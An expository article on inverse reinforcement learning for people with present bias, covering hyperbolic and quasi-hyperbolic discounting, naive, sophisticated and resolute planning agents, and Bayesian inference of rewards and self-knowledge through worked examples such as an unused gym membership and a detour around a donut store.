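# Inferring preferences from people who discount the future inconsistently: inverse reinforcement learning with naive and sophisticated present bias

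## Why inconsistent discounting makes preferences hard to read from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what someone values from what they do. These methods assume a model of how values lead to choices, then use it to infer values from a record of choices. The accuracy of the result depends on the model, and the usual model assumes people are more consistent than they are. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program could predict this person's smoking almost perfectly and still be wrong about what they value.

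The mistake does little harm to prediction, but it matters when people build systems that act on the inferred values. Social networks already choose stories and advertisements based on past behaviour, and a recommender that has inferred that a person likes cigarettes will keep offering them. The mistake also matters in situations with no precedent. If the smoker has never faced a ban on smoking at work, any prediction of whether they would welcome one has to come from the inferred values. It will probably be that they would not, with high confidence.

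### The standard model

IRL usually describes a person's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward function r(s, a), which gives the number the person assigns to taking action a in state s. Economists call this reward "utility". "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. For the smoker, a state might include the hour, the strength of the craving and whether there is a pack in the house, and the actions are to light up or not. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is an observed sequence of states and actions. The learner has to infer the reward function from trajectories.

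The value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s links a person's preferences to their choices. It is the immediate reward plus the rewards the person expects later, each given less weight the longer the delay. In standard discounting, a reward t steps away gets weight δ^t, where δ is between 0 and 1.

People don't do the same thing every time, so the model also needs randomness. Models commonly use the softmax rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(α × Q). At α = 0 the person chooses at random, and as α grows they nearly always take the best action. If two actions differ in value by one unit, the person chooses the better one 73% of the time at α = 1 and 95% of the time at α = 3.

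Econometricians estimate almost exactly this model under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the two literatures and show that they derive the same choice probabilities from different assumptions. Econometricians assume that the person always takes the best action, but that each action's reward includes a shock that only the person can see. If the shocks follow a type 1 extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities follow the softmax formula, which economists call multinomial logit, with α equal to one over the scale of the shocks. Machine-learning researchers more often treat the randomness as the person's own error, or as a built-in taste for mixing actions.

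The aims differ too. Econometricians mostly want to forecast the effects of untried policies, such as a lower tax on new cars in Denmark. IRL researchers want a reward function to train another agent. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. But because the formulas match, a result in one field about what choices can reveal usually holds in the other.

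Suppose the smoker lights up on nine occasions out of ten. Under softmax, the log odds of two actions equal α times the difference in their values, so at α = 1 the learner infers that the smoker values smoking about 2.2 units more than abstaining. A different α changes the size of this difference but never its sign, because the model assumes that the action a person takes most often in a given state is the one they value most there. The model can explain an occasional lapse as noise, but not a daily one. The learner must therefore conclude either that smoking is worth it to this person, even with the harm, or that they hardly care about the future.

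### Discounting and the preference reversal

The way out is to change the assumption about delay. A discount function d(t) gives the weight that a person puts now on a reward t steps away, with d(0) = 1. This literature mostly uses one of the following:

- Exponential: d(t) = δ^t. Each extra step of delay takes off the same fraction.
- Hyperbolic: d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where k sets the steepness. The weight drops fast at first and then flattens out.
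- Quasi-hyperbolic: the weights run 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Everything that isn't happening now takes a one-off cut of β, and after that the discounting is exponential.

A β below 1 is the simplest form of present bias, which is extra weight on immediate rewards. According to *Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015), psychologists proposed the hyperbolic curve, and economists adopted the β, δ version largely because it is easier to work with. O'Donoghue and Rabin have since come to think that the β, δ version also captures the psychology better, though they concede that little direct evidence compares it with the hyperbolic curve.

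Evans and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a choice between 100 dollars now and 110 dollars tomorrow, and the same choice with both dates 30 days later. The table shows each option's value today under each kind of discounting, with time in days.

| Discounting | 100 now or 110 tomorrow | 100 in 30 days or 110 in 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.99 | 100 against 108.9: wait | 74.0 against 80.6: wait |
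| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 100 against 55: take the 100 | 3.23 against 3.44: wait |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.8, δ = 1 | 100 against 88: take the 100 | 80 against 88: wait |

The hyperbolic chooser plans to wait for the 110 dollars but takes the 100 when day 30 arrives, despite having learned nothing new. This is a preference reversal, and a person who ranks the same options differently at different times in this way is time-inconsistent. The two inconsistent choosers in the table switch at different times. With k = 1, the hyperbolic chooser is indifferent when the 100 dollars are nine days away and prefers them from then on, whereas the quasi-hyperbolic chooser prefers the 110 until the day the 100 is available.

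An exponential discounter never reverses their preference when both rewards are delayed by 30 days, because the delay multiplies both values by the same δ^30. They would take the 100 dollars today only with a δ below about 0.91 per day, which leaves a reward one month away with less than 6% of its weight. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that even an exponential discounter who cares 1% more about today than about tomorrow must put a weight of 0.026 on next year. They think nobody discounts the future that steeply, so they count almost any noticeable impatience over short delays as evidence of present bias.

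It's best to read the dollars above as units of enjoyment, because discount functions apply to pleasures and pains at the time a person feels them, and people receive money at one time and spend it at another. Anyone who can freely borrow and save should take whichever payment is worth more at the market interest rate, however impatient they are. O'Donoghue and Rabin cite an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger that compared choices about money with choices about unpleasant work, and found present bias only in the choices about work.

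*Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) uses a simpler example, a choice between exercise and a nap. Suppose exercise brings 6 units of discomfort immediately and 8 units of health later, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. Exercising today is worth −6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2, so the person naps. Seen from today, exercising tomorrow is worth 0.5 × (−6 + 8) = +1, so they would gladly agree to it.

*Cardinal Anomalies* (2015) reports that scores of experiments have found preference reversals, some of them in nonhuman animals. People did not show reversals for small sums handed out within a single session, but they regularly do for relief from a loud noise, and for money when the delays run to weeks or years. The economist Richard Thaler produced the first experimental evidence of hyperbolic discounting in humans in 1981, using hypothetical choices. His subjects also discounted gains more than losses,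 and small amounts more than large ones, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to his Nobel prize (2017). These differences don't fit easily with any model that gives a person one discount function for everything, as most of the models here do.

Strotz (1956) proved the general result much earlier, in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showing that a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will keep confirming it only if they discount exponentially. The intuition is that someone dividing their spending between 1957 and 1958 must weigh those two years against each other the same way in 1956 as in 1957, and only a constant discount rate guarantees this.

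The proof assumes that the weight on a reward depends on how far away it is and not on its calendar date. In Strotz's example of champagne on a birthday, if I care about 26 September because it is my birthday, my weight on it has no reason to change as the day approaches. Ericson and Laibson likewise note that if all of a person's successive selves share one calendar-based discount function, the person stays consistent whatever the function's shape. They also warn that a discount rate can fall with delay without a self-control problem. Someone who doesn't know how likely a promised reward is to fall through will discount near delays more steeply than distant ones.

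### Foresight, and the planner and the doer

A discount function alone doesn't determine what a person will do, because the best action today depends on what they expect to do tomorrow. A naive agent plans as if its later selves will rank options as it does now. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts its later selves' choices and plans around them. A partially naive agent knows it is present-biased but underestimates by how much, so it expects its later selves to have a β between its true β and 1.

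O'Donoghue and Rabin credit Strotz with the distinction between naivety and sophistication, though Strotz formally analysed only the sophisticated case. A naive smoker says the next cigarette will be the last, while a sophisticated smoker flushes the pack down the toilet. Someone who has announced hundreds of times that they will quit tomorrow fits neither exponential discounting nor sophistication, and O'Donoghue and Rabin think such people are common enough to make naivety a serious hypothesis.

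*An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1977), a working paper published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1981, describes the same conflict in different terms. Thaler (2018), in *From Cashews to Nudges*, traces the idea to a dinner party where he took away a bowl of cashews the guests were eating. Everybody thanked him, which makes no sense if having more options is never worse. Shefrin and Thaler explain this by splitting a person into a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer. The doer cares only about present pleasure, and the planner wants the largest sum of the doer's pleasures over a lifetime. The planner can limit the doer's options, for instance by moving the nuts, or can make the doer feel guilty, which works but spoils some of the enjoyment.

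Strotz's selves take turns, whereas the planner and the doer are present at the same time. Economists have mostly preferred the β, δ model, and Thaler attributes this partly to its being easier to apply to new problems. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) brings the two-self idea into machine learning and gives the two selves separate rewards and discount rates. "Planner" and "doer" are also useful as loose shorthand when describing a β, δ agent, where the planner's view means the agent's preferences with β set to 1.

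### What the learner doesn't know

A learner that allows for all this must infer the reward function, the discounting, and how well the person foresees their own behaviour, and these are hard to separate. Suppose a cigarette gives 6 units of pleasure now and does its harm one step later, with δ = 1. A torn smoker who has β = 0.5 and puts the harm at 8 values smoking at 6 − 0.5 × 8 = 2. A contented smoker who has no present bias and puts the harm at only 4 also values it at 6 − 4 = 2. Softmax gives both the same probability of smoking at every α, so they can't be told apart by observing this one choice, however many times it is repeated.

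The two smokers do disagree about tomorrow's cigarette. Today, the torn smoker values it at 0.5 × (6 − 8) = −1 and would rather not have it, while the contented smoker still wants it. But this disagreement shows up in a trajectory only if the torn smoker can act today to prevent tomorrow's smoking, such as by throwing out the pack, and sees the need to. A naive torn smoker expects to abstain tomorrow anyway and so keeps the pack, just as the contented smoker does.

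Rawat and Rust stress that many different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. This difficulty exists even for perfectly consistent people, and inconsistent discounting adds to it. Econometricians often treat the discount factor as known, partly to keep the problem manageable. Evans and colleagues instead infer reward, discounting and foresight jointly.

Even if a learner gets all three right and knows that it is dealing with the torn, naive smoker, more data won't settle whether a system meant to help this person should offer the cigarette or hide it. The smoker wants it during the craving but did not want it the evening before. Strotz thought that the economist's usual answer, to respect the consumer's own choice, had no meaning here, because a person over time is in effect many people with competing claims. Almost sixty years later, O'Donoghue and Rabin reported that there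 was still no agreed criterion, although they favoured one themselves.

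## How naive and sophisticated agents plan

To infer preferences from choices, a learner needs a forward model that predicts what an agent will do in each state, given a reward function, a discount function and a degree of foresight. An exponential discounter can be modeled as finding the best plan and following it, but there is more than one reasonable way to model a time-inconsistent agent.

### The gym example

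*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example small enough to work by hand. A person can buy a gym membership or go home. After buying, they can exercise or go home, and exercising lets them enjoy the benefits one step later. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits +30 and going home 0. The person discounts hyperbolically with d(t) = 1/(1 + t), so rewards zero, one and two steps away get weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

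| Plan | Value to the first self, before buying | Value to the second self, after buying |
|---|---|---|
| Buy, exercise, enjoy | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |
| Buy, go home | −1 | 0 |
| Go home at once | 0 | no longer possible |

The first self would most like to buy the membership and exercise. The second self would rather go home. What happens depends on how the agent deals with this disagreement:

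- A naive agent finds the plan that looks best now, takes its first step, and then plans afresh. It buys the membership and goes home, which is the first self's least favourite outcome.
- A sophisticated agent works out that its second self will go home. That leaves a choice between −1 and 0, so it never buys.
- A resolute agent sticks to the plan its first self thought best, so it buys and exercises. This is the "pre-committed" agent that Strotz described in 1956, according to *Me, myself and I* (2020), a mathematical paper on sophisticated agents.

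The sophisticated agent foresees that it won't exercise, so it saves the membership fee, but it exercises no more than the naive agent. When deciding whether to buy, it would give up as much as 1 unit for a way to force its second self to exercise.

Skalse and Abate prove that under exponential discounting, all three definitions give the same policies, the ordinary optimal ones. A modeller who assumes exponential discounting therefore never has to choose between the definitions.

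### Planning with a delay counter

Evans and colleagues write the naive and sophisticated agents as one short recursive program. The program keeps a counter, the delay, for how many steps ahead of the present the agent is imagining. The value of taking action a in state s is

EU(s, a, delay) = U(s, a) / (1 + k × delay) + the average of EU(s′, a′, delay + 1)

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent predicts it will take there. The agent chooses by softmax, with EU in place of Q.

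The two types differ only in how they predict a′. The naive agent simulates its next choice at delay + 1, so the imagined later self weighs rewards exactly as the present self does. The sophisticated agent simulates that choice at delay 0, as the later self will see it. Both agents set the delay to 0 when they act, so the naive agent mispredicts its next choice because it simulated that choice at the wrong delay.

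In the gym example, with α large enough to remove noise, the naive agent simulates the second choice at delay 1. Exercising is then worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 and going home is worth 0, so the agent expects to exercise and values buying at −1 + 2 = 1. One step later, the delay resets to 0, exercising is worth −1, and the agent goes home. The sophisticated agent simulates the second choice at delay 0, so it expects to go home and values buying at −1.

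The sophisticated agent uses two delays for the same future event. It predicts its later choice using delay 0, but weighs the consequences of that choice by their actual delay from the present. If it used delay 0 for both, it would adopt its later self's preferences and have no conflict to plan around.

Evans and colleagues illustrate the program with two people walking through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, but it passes a donut store and she stops there. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store. If the longer route were closed and Beth valued the cafe highly enough, she would take the shortest route, correctly predicting that she could walk past the donuts. If she valued the cafe less, she would go straight to a different donut store, slightly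 closer to where she started.

Without noise, one table of values is enough to compute both the naive and the resolute policy. For each state and delay, the table holds the value of the best plan that starts in that state after that delay. The resolute agent uses the entry for the number of steps since it started, and the naive agent always uses the entry for delay 0. Computing the sophisticated policy requires backward induction, which works out what the last self will do, then what the self before it will do given that, and so on back to the present. The program must also record the value of each stretch of later behaviour as judged from every earlier delay, because the earlier selves disagree about that value.

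Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, turn naive planning into a problem about paths through a graph. Each edge has a cost, and the agent must get from a start node to a goal. At each node it looks for the cheapest path, counting the next edge in full and multiplying all later costs by β. It follows one edge and then recalculates. In their first example β is 0.5, and the three routes have these costs:

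| Route | Edge costs | True total | How it looks from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 |
| B | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 |
| C | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 |

The agent sets out on route B. Routes B and C share their first edge, and at the end of it the rest of B appears to total 8 + 4 = 12, while the rest of C appears to total 2 + 8 = 10. The agent therefore switches to C, whose actual total of 26 is the highest of the three routes. In this example, a naive agent takes route C whenever β is below 2/3 and route A whenever β is above 2/3. It never completes route B, even though it plans to take B whenever β is below 2/3.

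Watching the agent take route C would therefore show only that β is less than 2/3. Kleinberg and Oren prove that, in any graph, the number of different paths the agent can take across all values of β from 0 to 1 grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the graph. This means each path usually corresponds to a range of β.

They can also represent giving up if there is a reward at the goal and the agent is allowed to quit. Suppose the reward is 7, β is 0.5, and the path has two edges costing 1 and then 4. At the start, the path seems to cost 1 + 2 = 3 and the reward seems worth 3.5, so the agent sets off. After the first edge, the remaining cost is 4 and the reward still seems worth 3.5, so the agent quits. Later work, including *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026), studies how hard it is to compute a way to steer such an agent through a set of essential tasks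 without making it quit.

### Quasi-hyperbolic agents and believed β

With quasi-hyperbolic discounting the counter needs only two settings, now and later, because β applies only once. Economists therefore use two value functions in place of the counter. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, define them for a sophisticated agent. Leaving out random shocks for now, they are:

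- w(s, a) = u(s, a) + βδ × the average of v(s′)
- v(s) = u(s, a*) + δ × the average of v(s′), where a* is the action the agent expects to take in s

The agent chooses the action with the highest w. The function v measures how the present self rates what will happen later, and contains no β of its own. In an ordinary planning problem, the value of a state is the value of its best action. Here v(s) is usually lower, because the later self chooses a* to maximise w, not v. If β = 1, the two functions reduce to the standard recursion.

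The gym example works much the same way, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. The second self values exercising at −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1 and goes home, so v after buying is 0. A sophisticated first self predicts this and values buying at −1. A naive first self expects to exercise, so it puts v at −16 + 30 = 14 and values buying at −1 + 0.5 × 14 = 6.

O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), call the general solution a "perception-perfect strategy". In every period, the person takes the action that is best given their current preferences and their beliefs about what they will do later. These beliefs may be false. When they are true, as for a sophisticated agent, the strategy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of a game between the person's successive selves, in which each self does the best it can given what the later ones will really do.

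This definition leaves room for agents between the two extremes. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, introduced the believed β, which is the present bias a person expects their later selves to have. It equals the true β for a sophisticated agent and 1 for a naive one, with partially naive agents in between. Fang and Wang (2010), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, set out the computation in two steps:

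1. Solve for the strategy of a sophisticated agent whose β is the believed one. This is what the person expects to do.
2. In each state, find the action that is best under the true β, given the expectations from the first step. This is what the person does.

Only the second strategy produces the choices an observer sees. In the gym example, the second self exercises only if its β is at least 16/30, or about 0.533. A person whose true β is 0.5 but who believes it is 0.54 will therefore buy a membership and never use it.

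The model makes the strong assumptions that partially naive people are certain of their believed β and expect their later selves to keep believing it. O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge that their analysis also requires people not to learn fully from their lapses, or at least to keep underestimating the problem in each particular case.

An example in their 1999 paper shows how much beliefs can matter. Someone must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that week's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever they write it, and β is 0.5. A time-consistent person writes it in the first week and misses the worst film. A naive person would rather lose 5 next week, which feels like 2.5, than 3 today. They keep putting the report off for the same reason until the last Saturday, when they miss the best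 film. A sophisticated person writes the report in the second week. They know that in the third week they would put it off again, because losing 8 then would feel worse than losing 13 a week later. So in the second week they are choosing between losing 5 now and losing 13 later, which feels like 6.5.

Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, a set of lecture slides, works out what happens in between:

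| Believed β (true β = 0.5) | Week in which the person writes the report |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.615 | 2 |
| 0.615 to 0.625 | 1 |
| 0.625 to 1 | 4 |

In the narrow middle band, the person believes they would write the report in the third week but not in the second. Waiting would then mean missing the film worth 8, which feels like 4, so they write the report in the first week. If they were slightly more naive, they would finish in the last week. As believed β rises, behaviour can jump, and not always in the same direction.

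For any one decision problem, a person whose believed β is close enough to their true β behaves as if fully sophisticated. But Sarver also shows that for any gap between believed and true β, however small, there is some problem in which the partially naive person is much worse off from procrastinating, while a sophisticated person is not. The size of someone's error about their own β is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does, unless we also know the problem they face.

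Sophistication can also hurt. Suppose the person instead has a ticket for one of the four films. A time-consistent person waits for the last, worth 13. A naive person plans to do the same but gives in during the third week and sees the one worth 8. A sophisticated person foresees giving in then, concludes that in the second week they would settle for 5, and so sees the film worth 3 in the first week. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in one-off tasks, a sophisticated person never acts later than a naive one with the same β. Sophistication therefore helps when the cost is immediate, because it limits procrastination, but it can make a person take an immediate reward far too early.

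In other problems, foresight doesn't change observable behavior. *Sophisticated present bias*, a textbook-style chapter, describes someone with β = δ = 0.95 who can have 100 dollars next week or 110 the week after, and can change their mind in between. A naive person expects to wait for the 110 and a sophisticated person expects to take the 100, but both end up taking the 100.

### Where the definitions break down

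Skalse and Abate prove that when a decision problem is certain to end within a fixed number of steps, all three kinds of policy exist, whatever the discount function. They also show that some familiar properties of optimal policies no longer hold.

A resolute agent's policy may have to depend on the time as well as the state. Suppose an agent with d(t) = 1/(1 + t) reaches a state where it can have 2 now or 3 one step later. If it starts in that state, it values the options at 2 and 1.5 and takes the 2. If it started two steps earlier, its first self valued them at 2/3 and 3/4, so it waits for the 3. An observer therefore has to know when a resolute agent made its plan to predict what it will do. Naive and sophisticated agents can always follow policies that depend only on the current state, because each self measures delays from the present.

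As printed, Skalse and Abate's formula for the resolute agent's values discounts later rewards from the starting date but counts the current reward in full. Taken literally, it would value exercising at −16 + 30/3 = −6, and the resolute agent would go home. Their definition of a resolute policy requires discounting the current reward from the starting date too, which gives −16/2 + 30/3 = 2.

Sophisticated policies have a different problem, which is that ties matter. In ordinary planning, an agent that is indifferent between two actions can take either, and nothing changes for its earlier selves. With inconsistent preferences an earlier self may care a great deal. Skalse and Abate's example, again with d(t) = 1/(1 + t), goes like this:

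- The first self can stop and take 1/2, or continue.
- If it continues, the second self chooses between 1 immediately and 2 one step later. It values both at 1, so it is indifferent.
- The first self is not indifferent between them. It values the immediate 1 at 1/2 and the later 2 at 2/3.

If the second self always waits, the first self should continue. If the second self never waits, continuing is worth 1/2, the same as stopping, so the first self may stop. Both policies are sophisticated, but continuing has a different value under each. If we average the two policies, each self tosses a coin to choose its action. Continuing is then worth 7/12, which is more than stopping, yet the first self stops half the time, so the averaged policy is not sophisticated. The set of sophisticated policies is therefore not convex, and there is no single table of action values for which a policy is sophisticated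 exactly when it always takes a highest-valued action.

Skalse and Abate deal with this by choosing a "canonical" policy, in which an indifferent agent picks among its best actions with equal probability. Any problem of bounded length has exactly one such policy, so the sophisticated agent's values are well defined. This rule is a convention, and the theory doesn't imply that people break ties this way. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) instead assume that people who are indifferent always do the task. In the econometric models, exact ties almost never happen because of the random shocks to rewards.

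The difficulties are greater when there is no last period. With hyperbolic discounting, values can be infinite, because the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have no finite sum. Skalse and Abate therefore mostly study problems of bounded length. They also consider problems that are certain to end eventually but could last arbitrarily long. In one, an agent keeps returning to a choice between a small treat worth 1 and setting off on a long walk to a reward of 100. Setting off is worth about 3.3. If the agent expects to take the treat every time, taking it is worth only about 3.0, so it would rather set off now. If it expects to set off next time, taking one more treat first is worth about 4.1, so it would rather delay. Neither always taking the treat nor always setting off is therefore a sophisticated policy. The only sophisticated policy that depends on the state alone has the agent choose at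 random.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting with δ below 1 keeps the values finite, but backward induction still has no final period to start from. The modeller has to look for a strategy that is a best response to itself, meaning that the present self wants to follow it if all later selves will. Without randomisation, such a strategy may not exist. Abbring and colleagues prove that one does exist when rewards include the usual econometric shocks. They start from a guess at the probabilities of each later choice and work out the present self's choice probabilities given that guess. Because of the shocks, a small change in the guess changes these probabilities only slightly, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some guess must match the probabilities it produces. They also point out that Fang and Wang relied on an earlier existence theorem that doesn't cover their own model.

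The theorem allows more than one such strategy. Sarver describes a simple case, without shocks, of someone who would put off a task by one day but would rather do it now than put it off by two. For this person, "do it on odd days" and "do it on even days" are both consistent strategies. Larger models can have many more. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), the economists Krusell and Smith found a continuum of equilibria when they added quasi-hyperbolic discounting to a standard model of economic growth.

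Multiplicity also allows a person to put off a task forever, even when their believed β is correct. If the person in Sarver's example expected on even days to follow the odd-day strategy, and on odd days to follow the even-day strategy, they would always expect to do the task tomorrow and would never do it. O'Donoghue and Rabin rule this out by requiring that a person's belief about what they will do on any future day not change as that day approaches. The requirement stops people from switching between strategies, but doesn't determine which one they will follow. A learner that uses an infinite-horizon model has to assume which strategy the person follows or infer it from the data.

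### Whether the agent foresees its own noise

These models can include randomness in more than one way, since an agent that sometimes errs may or may not expect its later selves to err too.

Skalse and Abate compute the values as if every later self will take its best action, then apply softmax to them. Their agents, even the sophisticated one, therefore make mistakes that they don't expect. Evans and colleagues put softmax inside the recursion, so the simulated later choices are noisy too. The econometric models also let the agent foresee the randomness, but attribute it to shocks to the agent's tastes rather than to mistakes. The agent knows that each later self will see new shocks, choose accordingly, and enjoy the result, so having a choice is valuable in itself. At α = 1, adding a second option exactly as good as the first raises expected reward by about 0.69 units.

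These differences affect predictions. The table gives the probability that the agent buys a membership under each approach in the hyperbolic gym example with α = 1.

| Treatment of noise | Naive agent | Sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not foresee it | 73% | 27% |
| The agent foresees it as error | 68% | 39% |
| The agent foresees it as changing tastes | 73% | 46% |

A sophisticated agent that foresees its errors expects its second self to exercise by mistake 27% of the time. The first self wants the second to exercise, so foreseeing these mistakes raises the value of buying from −1 to −0.46. Foreseeing errors makes buying less attractive to the naive agent, because it then expects to exercise only 88% of the time.

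Putting softmax inside the recursion has the side effect of making naive agents expect their later selves to choose more erratically than they will. The agents simulate distant choices using discounted values, and discounting shrinks the differences in value, which makes softmax choices noisier. This would happen even with exponential discounting. If δ = 0.9, α = 1, and two actions differ in value by one unit, an agent will choose the better action 73% of the time, but ten steps beforehand it expects to do so only 59% of the time.

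A learner can make a wrong estimate here even if it models the agents' discounting correctly and treats them as sophisticated. Suppose it observes many sophisticated agents that foresee their own errors, and 39% of them buy the membership. If it assumes that they don't foresee these errors, it will estimate the cost of buying as 0.46 when the true cost is 1.

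## Inferring reward, discount rate and self-knowledge together

The planning models above predict choices from preferences, but a learner has to infer preferences from choices without knowing which model applies. Evans and colleagues started this line of work in their 2016 paper. They apply Bayes' rule to everything unknown about a person at once, so a choice can change the learner's estimates of that person's tastes, impatience and foresight together.

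### Bayes' rule over possible agents

A possible agent, written θ, has five components:

- p(s), the agent's beliefs about facts such as whether a restaurant is open
- U, the utility of each outcome
- Y, the agent's type, which is non-discounting, naive or sophisticated
- k, the steepness of hyperbolic discounting
- α, the softmax parameter

The learner wants the probability of each θ given the observed actions:

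P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

In the prior P(θ), Evans and colleagues give each component of θ an independent uniform distribution over a bounded range. To compute the likelihood P(actions | θ), the learner runs the planning program for the agent defined by θ in each state the person visited, with the delay counter at 0 because these are real choices. It then multiplies together the softmax probabilities of the actions the person took.

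Evans and colleagues wrote the agents in WebPPL, a language for writing programs that make random choices and inferring which choices probably led to a given output. A researcher can add a new bias by editing the agent program, without changing the inference procedure. Evans and colleagues replaced each continuous quantity with a grid of values and computed the posterior exactly by enumerating every combination.

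### One unused gym membership

The gym example is small enough to do this inference by hand. Suppose the learner is given the rewards, k = 1 and α = 1, and has to infer only whether the person is naive or sophisticated. It then observes the person buy a membership and go home.

| Type | Probability of buying | Probability of then going home | Likelihood | Posterior, from equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
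| Naive | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Sophisticated | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The learner can infer the person's type only from the purchase, not from going home. By the time the person goes home, both types face the same choice and have no later choice to predict.

The table assumes that the agents don't foresee their own noise. If they foresee it as error, as in Evans and colleagues' program, the likelihoods are 0.50 and 0.28, and the probability that the person is naive is only 0.64. In either case, the learner becomes more certain with each unused membership, provided the person doesn't learn from experience. After three, it would be 95% sure that the person is naive under the table's assumption, and 85% sure if the agents foresee their errors.

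The likelihoods also depend on the noise level, which the learner usually has to infer. Under the table's assumption, raising α to 3 changes the likelihoods to 0.91 for the naive type and 0.05 for the sophisticated type. At α = 0, where choices are random, both are 0.25. A sophisticated person is therefore most likely to have made these choices if they were choosing at random, so a learner that also infers α is mostly deciding between "naive" and "very noisy".

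Now suppose the learner doesn't know the rewards either. Consider someone who doesn't discount at all, but who likes having a membership (+1) and for whom the effort of exercise (−16 now) slightly outweighs its benefit (+15 later). Buying is worth 1 and exercising is worth −1, so this person buys with probability 0.73 and then goes home with probability 0.73, just like the naive person. If the learner starts with equal priors on the three candidates and sees someone buy a membership and then go home, it assigns 42% to the naive person, 16% to the sophisticated one and 42% to the one who likes having a membership.

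Observing more memberships won't break this tie, just as observing more cigarettes couldn't distinguish the torn smoker from the contented one. If the membership-lover hated exercise much more, they would almost always go home, and the likelihood would rise to 0.73. The learner would then favour the time-consistent explanation unless its prior made such tastes improbable.

A different situation could distinguish them. If the gym were closed for the season, the membership-lover would still buy a card 73% of the time, but the naive person only 27% of the time.

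### Donuts and the vegetarian cafe

In their examples, Evans and colleagues use the street grid from the previous section, where Alice sets out for the vegetarian cafe and stops at a donut store on the way, and Beth takes a detour around the store. Each restaurant gives the person an immediate utility on arrival and a delayed utility one step later.

Splitting the utility in this way lets the model represent temptation, where a person's desire for something rises sharply as they get close to it. Suppose a donut gives +10 on arrival and −10 one step later, and k = 1. The donut is worth 10 − 5 = 5 to a person at the door, but only 10/10 − 10/11, or about 0.09, to a person nine steps away.

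Under the model, Alice's route implies that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, the cafe must be worth more to her than the donuts, since she set out for it, but not so much more that she could walk past the donut store. Beth's detour implies that the cafe's utility is high enough, relative to her discount rate k, that she didn't settle for the nearest donuts, but not so high that she trusted herself to pass the store on the short route.

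A simplified version shows where these limits come from. Suppose each restaurant gives all its utility on arrival, nobody turns back, and there is no noise. The nearest donut store is two steps away, and an identical store is three steps away, on the short route to the cafe. The cafe is five steps away by the short route and seven by the detour. Let D be the utility of a donut and C the utility of the cafe.

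With k = 1, a naive person sets out for the cafe if C/6 is more than D/3, that is, if C is more than 2D. At the second donut store, the cafe is two steps further on, and the person stops if D is more than C/3. Alice's route therefore requires C to be between 2D and 3D.

A sophisticated person in the same range knows that the short route ends at the second donut store, which is worse than going to the nearer one. They therefore choose between the nearer store, worth D/3, and the detour, worth C/8. They take the detour if C is between about 2.67 and 3 times D, and above that they no longer need it.

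| k | C/D that produces the abandoned route (naive) | C/D that produces the detour (sophisticated) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 0.5 | 1.75 to 2 | none |
| 1 | 2 to 3 | 2.67 to 3 |
| 2 | 2.2 to 5 | 3 to 5 |

Someone who doesn't discount takes either route here only by mistake, so a model that allows only consistent agents has to treat the behaviour as noise. The ranges also shift upwards as k rises, so a learner that underestimates someone's k will tend to underestimate how much they like the cafe.

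These ranges are narrow, and a Bayesian learner gives less weight to an explanation that works only for a narrow range of values. If C and D are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10, and k = 1, then one pair in 12 produces Alice's route and one in 48 produces Beth's. If the two donut stores can instead differ in quality, a person with no discounting will go to the store on the cafe route whenever it is their favourite of the three restaurants, which is true for one combination in three. Without other evidence, the learner should consider it more likely that Alice just likes that store best.

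A false belief could also explain Beth's detour. Suppose the detour passes a noodle shop that is closed. Beth may have been avoiding donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. Her route is most probable when she likes noodles a lot if the learner assumes she thought the shop was open, but it gives no evidence about how much she likes them if the learner assumes she knew it was closed. The learner therefore needs the joint posterior, because listing the most probable value of each component separately would not show which values go together.

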